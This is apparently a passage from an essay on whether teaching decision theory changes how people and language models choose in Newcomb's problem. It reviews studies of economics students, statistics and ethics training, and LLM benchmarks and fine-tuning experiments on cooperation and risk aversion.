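Two groups of 100 students could take the same course and write the same exam answer in favour of two boxes, yet choose differently. In the first group, the course has changed only what the students say, and they would still take one box. Students in the second group would take both. The predictor forecasts what people will do, so with 99% accuracy it would fill the opaque box for 99 students in the first group and one in the second. The first group would average $990,000 and the second $11,000.

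(The students in the first group are lucky that the predictor doesn't rely on exam papers. If it did, it would leave their boxes empty, and they would take one box and get nothing.)

Taking the course to heart appears to cost students $979,000 on average. Causal theorists accept both averages but deny that comparing them shows anyone what to choose, because the two groups faced boxes with different contents. The next table keeps the contents fixed and changes only what the students take.

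| | Boxes filled for the students converted in words | Boxes filled for the students converted in disposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If all 100 take one box | $990,000 each on average | $10,000 each on average |
| If all 100 take both boxes | $991,000 each on average | $11,000 each on average |

Causal theorists compare the figures within a column, where taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Evidential theorists compare $990,000 with $11,000, since those are the averages people can expect when the predictor is this good. They see little point in considering the other two figures, which would occur only if the predictor were wrong about nearly everyone in a group.

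Whether CDT recommends taking the course depends on when the predictor acts. If the predictor will examine students after the course ends, enrolling may turn a student into a two-boxer and so cause the predictor to leave the opaque box empty. CDT then recommends staying away or finding some way to remain a one-boxer. If the predictor has already filled the boxes, the course can't affect them, and learning to take both is worth an extra $1,000. A trained student who pays to commit herself to one box before the prediction is following CDT correctly, so an experimenter who wants to learn which theory she follows has to offer the choice after the prediction.

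### Four tests of a changed disposition

Tracking the same students through a decision theory course would show whether their stated answers to Newcomb's problem change. Researchers would also need random assignment, real payoffs, Newcomb-like problems that aren't identified as such, and a follow-up long after the exam to find out whether the course changes how students would choose.

A university could remove selection by holding a lottery for places in an oversubscribed seminar on decision theory and giving the losers an equally demanding course on something else. If selection explains the whole gap between experts and others, the two groups should answer alike afterwards. A third group could take a seminar taught by committed one-boxers, because the Less Wrong survey suggests that the teacher matters a lot. Researchers should count everyone who won a place, including those who drop out,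 because excluding dropouts would reintroduce selection.

Real payoffs don't have to be large. Suppose a predictor is right 75% of the time about both kinds of chooser, the opaque box holds either $40 or nothing, and the transparent box holds $10. EDT then values one-boxing at $10 more than two-boxing, and CDT values two-boxing at $10 more. With the stakes equal, someone who hedges between the theories follows whichever she thinks more likely. If the transparent box holds only $1, she takes one box as long as her credence in EDT is above 5%. Offering each student both versions would distinguish hedging from near-certainty. In the $10 version, credence in backward causation would have to exceed 25% to justify one-boxing, so a faint suspicion of it wouldn't matter.

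Students shouldn't learn what was in the opaque box until they have made all their choices. Otherwise they would learn to one-box from the payoffs, much as Elga's cats learn from the shocks. Students should also say how likely they think the predictor was to be right about them. A student who doubts the predictor can take both boxes without being a causal decision theorist, as with the untrained two-boxers who were glad to learn they had taken the money.

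Problems that aren't labelled as versions of Newcomb's problem test whether a student applies what she has learned without being prompted. She could play a prisoner's dilemma for money against someone who has answered a long questionnaire almost exactly as she did, or decide what to do in a disguised version of Elga's outlets. Lecturers usually draw the payoff table themselves, with a column for each prediction. Schmidtz and Wright point out that the table can also have one column for a correct prediction and one for a mistaken prediction, in which case neither option dominates. A student who has to draw her own table might draw that one and not see that the dominance argument applies.

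The set should also include problems in which the choice does have an effect, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the partner can respond in the next round and CDT can recommend cooperating. A student who defects even when she expects her partner to retaliate may have learned a slogan about taking the extra money rather than causal reasoning.

Finally, someone unconnected with the course should repeat all this a year later, when the students have no examiner to please.

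The table shows what each explanation predicts for students who won a place in a standard seminar, compared with those who lost the lottery.

| What the course did | Verdict on Newcomb's problem | Choices for real money | Unlabelled problems | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, and selection explains the gap | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Taught the expected answer | More two-boxing | No difference | No difference | Verdicts drift back |
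| Corrected a misreading of the setup | More two-boxing | More two-boxing | No difference where the causal facts were already clear | The correction lasts if students remember it |
| Raised credence in CDT among students who hedge | More two-boxing | More two-boxing at $10, less change at $1 | Choices depend on the stakes | Lasts as long as the new credence |
| Changed the disposition | More two-boxing | More two-boxing at both amounts | More causal choices, including cooperation where it has good effects | Still there |

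Every explanation except selection predicts the same change in verdicts, and a survey would record only that change. It would also be unclear what to conclude if the taught students two-boxed for money but treated the unlabelled problems as everyone else does. They may have kept their old principle and corrected only their understanding of the boxes, or they may not have noticed that the problems are alike. The experimenters could then point out the similarity and let them choose again. Students who had missed the similarity should now switch, while those who had kept their old principle should have no reason to.

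## What training in economics, statistics and ethics does to conduct

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether a course in decision theory changes people's choices in Newcomb's problem, but economists have run rougher experiments on their own students. Economics courses often assume that people are self-interested, and those that cover game theory teach the dominance argument that two-boxers rely on. For more than forty years, researchers have compared how economics students and other people behave when real money is at stake. In *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, Carter and Irons (1991) asked whether economics attracts people who already care about incentives or teaches students to behave as if they do. The same question arises about decision theorists.

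### Economics students keep more for themselves

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, had participants divide tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned its owner one cent. A token in the group account earned a group of 80 an average of 2.2 cents in total, of which the contributor received less than 0.03 cents. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by contributing nothing and free-riding on the others.

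In the basic version, 32 high school students put 42% of their tokens in the group account. In a later version, 32 first-semester graduate students in economics put in 20%. The groups weren't well matched, since the economists were older and probably mostly men. The economists' tokens were also worth twice as much, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because other participants who played for doubled stakes contributed 47%.

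Marwell and Ames had also asked a panel of experts, nearly all economists, what ordinary participants would contribute in a similar version of the game. The experts predicted about 20% on average, which matched only the economics students' contributions. The ordinary participants contributed 51%.

Only two of the 32 graduate students could name the theory behind the experiment. This suggests that they were already inclined to free-ride when they arrived, although most had presumably studied some economics before and could have absorbed its way of thinking without knowing the theory's name.

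Carter and Irons used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Economics majors behaved more self-interestedly than other students in both roles.

The responder's decision resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The proposer has already made the offer, and accepting it always pays more than rejecting it. But a proposer who expects a particular responder to reject low offers has a reason to offer her more. So a responder who learns in class to accept any offer gains from the lesson only if the proposer doesn't know she took the class.

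### A dollar more whatever the partner does

The prisoner's dilemma is an even closer match to Newcomb's problem. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had 267 students play it once with each of two partners. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Defecting therefore paid $1 more whatever the partner did, just as two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box.

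EDT can recommend cooperating. If a player thinks her partner will make the same choice as she does with probability *p*, she expects 2*p* dollars from cooperating and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from defecting. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 75%, which is a lot of confidence to have about a stranger after a short conversation.

Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. The economics majors included more men, who defected more often, but a difference of about 17 percentage points remained after Frank and colleagues adjusted for sex, year of study and the conditions of the game. The gap nearly vanished (28.6% against 25.9%) when students could promise each other to cooperate, even though the promises were unenforceable and the choices secret. Without promises, economics majors defected in 71.8% of their choices and other students in 47.3%.

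Economics students may care less about the other player, so these figures don't show that they are better at dominance reasoning. To find out whether economics students defected only because they expected others to, Frank and colleagues asked 31 students in an advanced economics course and 41 other students what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate. Fifty-eight percent of the economics students and 34% of the others said they would defect.

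EDT and CDT agree that a player who already knows her partner's choice should defect if all she wants is money. Those who would still cooperate must want something else, such as a fair outcome. When students were asked what they would do if they knew their partner's choice, the gap between economics students and others was 24 points, about the same as in the paid games without promises. A difference in decision theory would therefore explain little of the gap in those games. The comparison is rough, because different students took part and the known-partner question was hypothetical. But it is a good reason not to treat the prisoner's dilemma results as evidence that economics turns people into causal decision theorists.

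Expectations may also affect choices. In *The games economists play*, Gerlach (2017) had 165 students at a British university decide how much of £12 to give to another player, while a third player could pay to overrule the split. Economics students offered £2.83 on average, while arts and science students offered about £4.80. The economics students had a similar idea of a fair offer but expected others to offer less, which partly explained their own low offers. Similarly, a course might lead students to take both boxes just by making them doubt the predictor.

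### Were they like that before the course?

Frank and colleagues looked for an effect of training by comparing students in different years. In the games without promises, the defection rate among students outside economics was 53.7% in the first two years of college and 40.2% in the last two. Among economics majors it was 73.7% and 70.0%. The gap between the groups grew from 20 points to 30, so the younger students showed about two-thirds of the gap found among the older ones. The rest might come from teaching, or from who stayed in the major, since the younger and older students were different people.

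Frank and colleagues also surveyed students in September and again in December. Students estimated how likely they and other people would be to return a lost envelope containing $100, and to report a billing error in their own favour. By December, more students gave less honest answers in a microeconomics course that emphasised the prisoner's dilemma than in one taught by a specialist in Maoist China, and the shift was smallest in an astronomy class. They took this as a sign that teaching had some effect, but reported no test of whether chance could explain the differences.

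The evidence for this result is weak. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, asked the same questions in two economics classes, a biology class and a psychology class, and found no changes over the semester that were significant at the 5% level. They also found that the class with the largest shift in the original survey had started out giving more cooperative answers than the others, so its answers may simply have moved back towards the average.

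Yezer and colleagues then measured what students did with lost money. They left 64 unsealed, stamped and addressed envelopes in classrooms at George Washington University, each containing ten $1 bills and a note about repaying a loan. Of the 32 envelopes left before advanced economics classes, 18 came back with the money (56%), compared with 10 of the 32 left before classes in other subjects (31%). With so few envelopes, the difference could be from about 1 to 45 percentage points, but its direction still counts against the view that economics makes people selfish in general.

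The letters also show how poorly survey answers can predict conduct. On average, students in the survey put their chance of returning a stranger's $100 at 68%, and a stranger's chance of returning theirs at 25%. Overall, 44% of the envelopes came back. The survey was in introductory classes and involved a larger sum, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but students seem to have overestimated their own honesty. An economics student who admits that she might keep the money may be more candid than her classmates rather than less honest.

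Returning a letter isn't much like Newcomb's problem, because there is no prediction and the finder only decides whether to keep somebody else's money. Donating isn't much like it either, but donation records follow the same students over time. From 1999 to 2002, students at the University of Washington could give $3 to either of two organisations each time they registered for classes, as Yoram Bauman explained in The New York Times (2011). One was WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and the other lobbied for affordable tuition. In a given quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG and 10% to the tuition group, according to an excerpt on the blog Overcoming Bias. Among other arts and sciences majors, the figures were 8% and almost 15%.

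*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) found that economics majors gave less because less generous students chose the major, with no sign that their courses changed them. Students with other majors did give less after taking economics. Perhaps the economics majors started with too little generosity of this kind for their courses to reduce it noticeably.

If teaching decision theory works like this, researchers should look for its effect in students who take only one course. Future specialists may be the wrong group to study, because many of them may have favoured two boxes before they studied it.

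However, economics may have changed the students' politics rather than their generosity. A post on Econlib (2011) discusses the economist Steven Landsburg's objection that a student who declines to fund a left-leaning group or a tuition lobby needn't be selfish, because she may think the cause is bad.

Other studies that separate selection from teaching have mostly found selection effects. Frey and Meier (2003) also studied donations and found that economics students gave less from the start and that training had no effect. They quote Carter and Irons, who concluded that economists are "born, not made" because a difference was already present among freshmen.

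*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024), a more recent study, used paid games instead of donations to compare students in four intermediate microeconomics courses with students in a nutrition course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The 207 participants played at the start and end of a semester, and also earned money for good guesses about what other people would do. The economics students began slightly less generous, but their choices and guesses changed no more than those of the nutrition students. In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (2024), Girardi suggests that a single course may not have a deep enough influence, or that students understand that a simplified model isn't advice on how to live.

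### A short lesson on how to play

Reading a single page on the prisoner's dilemma can affect conduct immediately, though a semester of economics may do little. In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) had 276 first- and second-year students at Santa Clara University play several games for money, read one of three randomly assigned short lessons, and then play the games again.

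The main lesson was titled "How to play games such as those you just played". It taught students that economists assume people want to maximise their own payments, and used that assumption to work through the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. The control lesson explained how economists represent games, but not how to play them. The table gives the average choices before and after each lesson.

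| Game and what it measured | Lesson on how to play | Control lesson | Did the lesson work through this game? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma: share who defected | 59% → 82% | 63% → 74% | Yes |
| Ultimatum game: amount offered out of $20 | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.37 → $7.76 | Yes |
| Dictator game: amount given away out of $20 | $4.89 → $3.10 | $5.07 → $4.72 | No |
| Public-goods game: amount contributed out of $20 | $6.99 → $5.99 | $6.83 → $6.45 | No |

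Defection rose by 12 points more after the lesson on how to play than after the control lesson. Chance could just about explain that difference, but it is a less likely explanation for the 16-point difference among students who had answered the comprehension questions correctly. The changes in the ultimatum game were larger and clearer. Students who had already studied economics or game theory responded at least as strongly as the others.

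The two games that the lesson left out are the best available test of whether students apply a taught argument to new problems. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of her $20 to give to another, who has no say. She can see without a dominance argument that giving nothing leaves her with the most money. Students gave less after the lesson, so they seem to have taken from it the idea that they should look after themselves.

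The public-goods game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with four players. A student got back 37.5 cents for every dollar she contributed, so contributing nothing was best for her whatever the others did. Students who had just read the same argument for a two-player game cut their contributions by only 62 cents more than the control group did, a difference that chance could easily explain. They may have accepted that they should maximise their own payment but not seen how, because a pot that multiplies everybody's money by 1.5 looks like a good investment. Students who had understood the rules of the public-goods game cut their contributions somewhat more, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak. An effect as large as the one in the dictator game also remains possible.

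A student of decision theory could likewise apply the argument for two-boxing when she sees two boxes, and miss it when it comes up with four players and a pot of money. (A change that did appear in the four-player game could still reflect selfishness rather than causal reasoning.)

The third lesson told students how people had played these games in experiments. It had almost no effect, although students did respond to an argument about how to play. This is weak evidence against the idea that students of decision theory take both boxes mainly to fit in. But the players described in the lesson were students much like those taking it, and hearing what experts do might have been more persuasive.

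This experiment supports only limited conclusions. Students played again right after reading instructions meant to help them play, and nobody checked how they behaved a week later. Their choices were real, but some students may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Ifcher and Zarghamee point out that teachers exert the same kind of pressure in class. Girardi's students, by contrast, took a whole semester of economics and had no lesson on how to play just before the second round of games. Teaching the dominance argument could therefore lead many students to two-box that afternoon, with few still doing so a year later.

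### Rules that students use outside class

Research on teaching statistics offers better evidence that a rule can carry over to new problems. Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones (*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, 1986). Some participants learned the abstract rule, some studied worked examples, and some did both. All three groups then used the rule more often than untrained people when explaining everyday events.

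Fong and colleagues also tested students on a problem that wasn't presented as statistical. They telephoned people taking a statistics course, some at the start of the term and some at the end, for what seemed to be a survey about sports. They asked why some baseball players have extremely high batting averages early in the season, although nobody finishes the season with one that high. Students near the end of the course were more likely to explain that a player can easily be lucky for a few weeks. Everyone they called had chosen the course, so the choice of subject can't account for the difference. But the callers recorded only explanations, so we can't tell whether the course also changed students' choices, such as which player they would bet on.

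Richard Larrick, James Morgan and Nisbett (1990) came closer to measuring conduct in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*. They taught students to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort that they can't get back. For example, someone bored by a film they have paid for should leave, because staying won't refund the ticket. In a seemingly unrelated telephone survey weeks later, trained students were more likely to report having given up on something they had paid for, though nobody observed them doing so.

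The lesson about sunk costs is much like the argument for taking two boxes, since both involve disregarding something in the past that the choice can't affect. But under both EDT and CDT, a bored person should leave the cinema, so a student can use the rule without choosing between the theories, and she has little reason to resist it once she understands it. In Newcomb's problem, a student who hears that the contents are already settled can still see that the people who ignored this argument are rich. Success in teaching sunk costs shows that a short lesson can affect how people act in ordinary life weeks later, but this may be much harder to achieve with a rule that has a serious rival.

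### Ethicists at dinner

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. They asked about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and several other matters, and checked some answers against records of behaviour. The ethicists held stricter views on some issues, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue.

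The difference was most striking for meat. Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors outside philosophy. Ethicists and professors outside philosophy therefore differed by 41 points in opinion but only about 8 points in reported conduct, and a difference that small could be chance in a survey of this size.

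People with years of expertise in ethics seem to hold very different opinions about eating meat from people without it, but to eat meat at fairly similar rates. The comparison doesn't show what teaching ethics would do, because people who already worry about right and wrong may be more likely to go into the field. It could also miss a modest effect, since a single question about last night's dinner would often fail to detect a drop in meat-eating of 7 or 8 percentage points.

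An experiment with students did detect an effect of about that size. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Students read an article, had a 50-minute discussion and could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

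The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% for students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% for the rest. The teaching therefore changed students' conduct as well as their opinions, and the evidence for this doesn't rely on self-reports.

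In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers taught meat ethics to 730 students and showed half of them a video with footage of factory farms. The share of larger purchases that included meat again fell, from 51% to 42%, but held steady among students who had not taken the class. The video had no detectable effect on opinions but may have added to the effect on purchases. It is still unclear how much of the change came from the argument and how much from the discussion or the video.

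Choosing what to eat is very different from Newcomb's problem. The students weren't choosing between two decision theories, and nobody had predicted their choices. A student who agrees with the argument has to give up food she likes several times a week while her friends keep eating it, whereas a new two-boxer has no habit to break and only has to take a second box. In that respect, a changed opinion should affect conduct more easily in Newcomb's problem. But the new two-boxer also has to accept that the opaque box is probably empty, and a lesson that persuades her on paper may not be enough when a million dollars is at stake.

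### Experts and the order of questions

Training could also affect how steady people's judgments are without moving them in any particular direction. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether philosophers are better at resisting an irrelevant influence, the order in which they read a set of cases. It found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and in people without their training. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

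In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects of order or wording on their judgments. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the very issue, or said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less susceptible.

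These experiments recorded verdicts on moral puzzles, and nobody seems to have run similar ones on Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists may give steadier answers to a problem they have argued about for years. The PhilPapers Surveys can't show whether they do, because both used the same short question.

The order in which students meet the examples could easily affect their choices. Most people think that the smoker in Ninan's example, whose cigarettes are harmless, has no reason to quit, and someone who has just said so may be more willing to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Having just read about Elga's Professor Causey shocking himself may instead make someone more willing to take one. A lecturer who always discusses the smoker before Newcomb's problem might therefore lead students to take both boxes partly through the order of her examples. She could test this by giving half the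 class Newcomb's problem first.

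## Fine-tuning a language model towards a decision theory

Experiments on the effects of teaching can use language models instead of students. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to write from an enormous body of text. A developer can later fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples to change how it responds. Fine-tuning a model only on examples that argue for taking both boxes is a lot like giving it a course in causal decision theory (CDT).

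Like a course in decision theory, fine-tuning may change what a model says about Newcomb's problem without changing how it makes other decisions. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand essays in favour of two-boxing, and it then answers "both boxes" every time. A manufacturer uses one copy of the model to buy parts, and the supplier uses another copy to sell them. Each copy can bargain honestly or bluff. Bluffing earns a copy's firm a little more whatever the other copy does, but both firms do worse if both copies bluff than if both are honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma between nearly identical players. A model that had adopted causal decision theory would bluff, while one that had only learned what to write about Newcomb's problem might bargain as it did before the fine-tuning.

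Verdicts and choices are harder to tell apart in a model than in a person, because nobody can pay a model. Its answer to "what would you do?" is a verdict. Playing a game for points or placing an order through software is closer to a choice, though the model probably has nothing at stake.

### Questions with and without a right answer

Caspar Oesterheld, who gathered the polls of Newcomb's problem with Treutlein in 2017, later published a test of how models handle such problems with his colleagues, *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). In a Newcomb-like problem, an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, do. The current version of the test, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

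Of these, 407 are capability questions, which have objectively correct answers. A capability question might describe a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies and ask what CDT recommends. The correct answer is "defect", even for someone who thinks CDT is wrong. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. They have no agreed answers, so researchers record how often a model's answers match what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends.

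Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores also gave more answers that leaned towards EDT. The pattern has lasted. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) mention in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

Among philosophers, the relationship is reversed, with specialists favouring two-boxing more than anyone else. Yet current models can score near the maximum on multiple-choice tests of decision theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, where guessing would score 40%. Anyone who takes the specialists' preference as evidence that understanding leads to two-boxing has to explain why it seems to lead models to a different choice.

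The tendency of stronger models to lean towards EDT is only limited evidence for one-boxing, because strong and weak models, like professors and undergraduates, differ in many ways besides understanding. Stronger models are usually newer, and their developers trained them on different text. Some of that text may come from one-boxers on Less Wrong, or from writers they have influenced. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the lean towards EDT about as well as capability does.

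The benchmark's creators tested one simple explanation, that all models lean towards EDT equally and the stronger ones just apply the preference more reliably. They took groups of questions about the same scenario and found that a model's general ability still predicted its attitude after controlling for how well it understood that scenario.

A model with an EDT-leaning score may not be an evidential decision theorist, because on most of the attitude questions EDT agrees with functional decision theory, roughly the view that one should choose as if setting the output of every copy of one's decision procedure. When users ask models which theory they prefer, the models typically pick functional decision theory or a closely related theory over EDT. Some questions also measure more than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will push an agent towards causal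 reasoning, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone could say no simply because it's her program.

### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs that Frank and colleagues had offered students, but in points instead of dollars (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). In the prompt, they instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They collected ten responses at each level.

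With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The similarity score changed that for most of them.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then a sharp switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
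| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, rising to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every level, with a slow rise |

A causal decision theorist who treats the score as only a correlation defects even at 100%, as GPT 5.4 mini did. In its written reasoning, that model tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control. Other models calculated the average points for each choice, as an evidential decision theorist would. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *b* and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2*b* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when *b* is above 50%. In a few responses, the model assumed instead that an agent who didn't match it would do the opposite, which raises the threshold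 to 75%, as in the students' game. Six models reached full cooperation, at scores between 60% and 80%.

Kundu and colleagues turned the first calculation into a general rule. Under this rule, a strategy is stable if no player would gain by switching, given that each other player would also switch with probability *b*. When *b* is zero, this is the Nash equilibrium of standard game theory, in which players assume that nobody else will switch with them. When *b* is one, the players are exact copies and can only settle on whatever is best for all of them.

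The rule predicts some of the models' behaviour well. Tripling every payoff leaves the threshold at 50%, and it barely changed what the models did. Giving each player 3 extra points when the other cooperates lowers the threshold to 20%, because cooperating now earns 5*b* and defecting still earns 1. When the benefits of cooperation were increased in this way, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%.

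The prediction fails with three players. In that game, each player can put 1 point into a pot, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. A contributor gets back half a point from her own contribution and another half for each other player who contributes, so contributing is worthwhile when 0.5 + *b* exceeds 1. This is the same 50% threshold as before, but the models cooperated much less. Ifcher and Zarghamee's students had similar trouble with the dominance argument they had just read when it came up in a four-player game. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, although the information was equivalent.

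Some prompts included a supposed source for the similarity score, such as personality tests, moral dilemmas, the Newcomb benchmark, or random coin tosses and die rolls. Agreement between two sets of coin tosses is no evidence about anyone's decisions, so an evidential decision theorist would ignore it and defect. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases when the score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

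So a model can cooperate at high similarity, as EDT recommends, without responding to the evidence that would justify cooperating. People do something like this too. Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. The coin tosses show that some of the six models that might pass for evidential decision theorists in the table above are responding largely to the word "similar".

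Students in the experiments on economics students may have cooperated or defected because of how much they cared about the other player. The models' written reasoning helps to check for this motive. A second model searched the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Getting more points for oneself was important in all conditions, and concern for the group's total was mostly absent. The idea that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. But the written reasoning may leave out what produced the choice.

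In the last part of the study, five of the models played one another, given scores for how closely their real answers to another test agreed. An average payoff of 1 would mean that everyone defected, and 2 that everyone cooperated. The average was 1.43 when the scores came from the Newcomb benchmark, 1.71 when they came from a personality test, and 1.02 when they came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed. Agreement on decision theory questions should be better evidence of how another model will play than agreement on a personality test, but it produced less cooperation. The models may have responded mainly to how high the score was.

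Playing these games is closer to real behavior than answering questions about attitudes, but it resembles a person playing for imaginary money. Most of the nine models were cheaper ones run at low reasoning effort, and with ten responses, a cooperation rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 points. Kundu and colleagues used the Newcomb benchmark to produce similarity scores, not to predict which models would cooperate, so their results can't show how well models' stated attitudes match their play.

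### What fine-tuning has carried over so far

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a model on causal or evidential reasoning and then tests it on problems that don't look like Newcomb's. The closest work trains models in some other principle of choice and tests whether they apply it to problems unlike those in training.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues taught six small models to act on their own beliefs in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). One of their cases describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of his courses. The model first estimates how likely he is to drop out. In a separate session, it decides whether to offer him support, given that unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. If *p* is the chance that he drops out, offering support has an expected cost of 100(1 − *p*) and withholding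 it has an expected cost of 1,000*p*, so the model should offer support whenever *p* is above 9.1%.

On this simple task, the models initially chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just stated, and they changed those probabilities when only the costs had changed. Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own earlier estimates, paired with the actions that followed from them. They kept five of the 20 subject areas out of training, along with some of the ways of presenting the decision, such as an insurance policy or a bet. The fine-tuned models were much more coherent, and in many cases the improvement extended to the subjects and presentations left out of training.

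This is encouraging for teaching a model a principle, but EDT and CDT agree about all of these cases, so learning to compare two expected costs doesn't require a model to give up a rival rule it already follows. The same method could be useful for Newcomb's problem because it could distinguish a change of principle from a corrected belief about the boxes. An experimenter could ask a model in one session how likely the predictor is to be right about it and whether its choice can affect what the boxes contain, then offer it the boxes in another session. If fine-tuning changed the model's choice but not those beliefs, a corrected belief would be a much less plausible explanation for the change.

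Yamin and colleagues also found that models did worse when taught two skills at once. In some of the problems, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and trained models to point out what was missing instead of deciding. The models learned to do this but became worse at solving the complete problems. Five of the six did best as two separately trained copies, one to check whether the problem was complete and the other to solve it. A model trained in CDT would also need two skills, because it has to recognise whether its choice affects the outcome before it can apply the theory. If it defects in a repeated game where the other player will retaliate, it may have learned the right principle but misread the situation.

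Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil a disposition, which is closer to what a course in decision theory might do. They wanted models to be cautious with money, valuing *x* dollars at −*e*^(−0.01*x*). A coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 to such an agent, so it takes a sure $40 instead. But it still turns down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600, which is worth about $138 to it.

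The researchers wrote short first-person descriptions of this character, such as a statement that "I am risk-averse" about money and other resources. One copy of a model, the teacher, had the description in its instructions. Another copy answered open-ended questions about risky decisions without the description, and was trained to respond more as the teacher would have. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies directly on worked answers to the kind of multiple-choice question used in the main test.

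Both groups then took tests that neither had trained for. Some embedded the decision in a longer task, some replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", and others required the model to act through a software tool instead of picking an answer. Averaged over four such tests, the best character-trained copies of the two Qwen models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for the copies trained on worked answers. For the two Gemma models, training on worked answers did as well as character training or better.

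When the question no longer offered a menu of options, the copies trained on worked answers often fell back on their training format and put the whole budget into the gamble, as if they had memorised the answers. The larger character-trained Gemma model was instead too cautious on every item that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Some general caution had carried over from its training, but it was cruder than the formula in the description.

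Fine-tuning for caution also shifted the models' answers about decision theory. On DTBench, agreement with EDT fell somewhat in all four models, and agreement with CDT rose in three. The fall in EDT agreement may be due to chance, because four models that were each equally likely to move either way would all move in the same direction about one time in eight. A separate measure of one-boxing changed only modestly.

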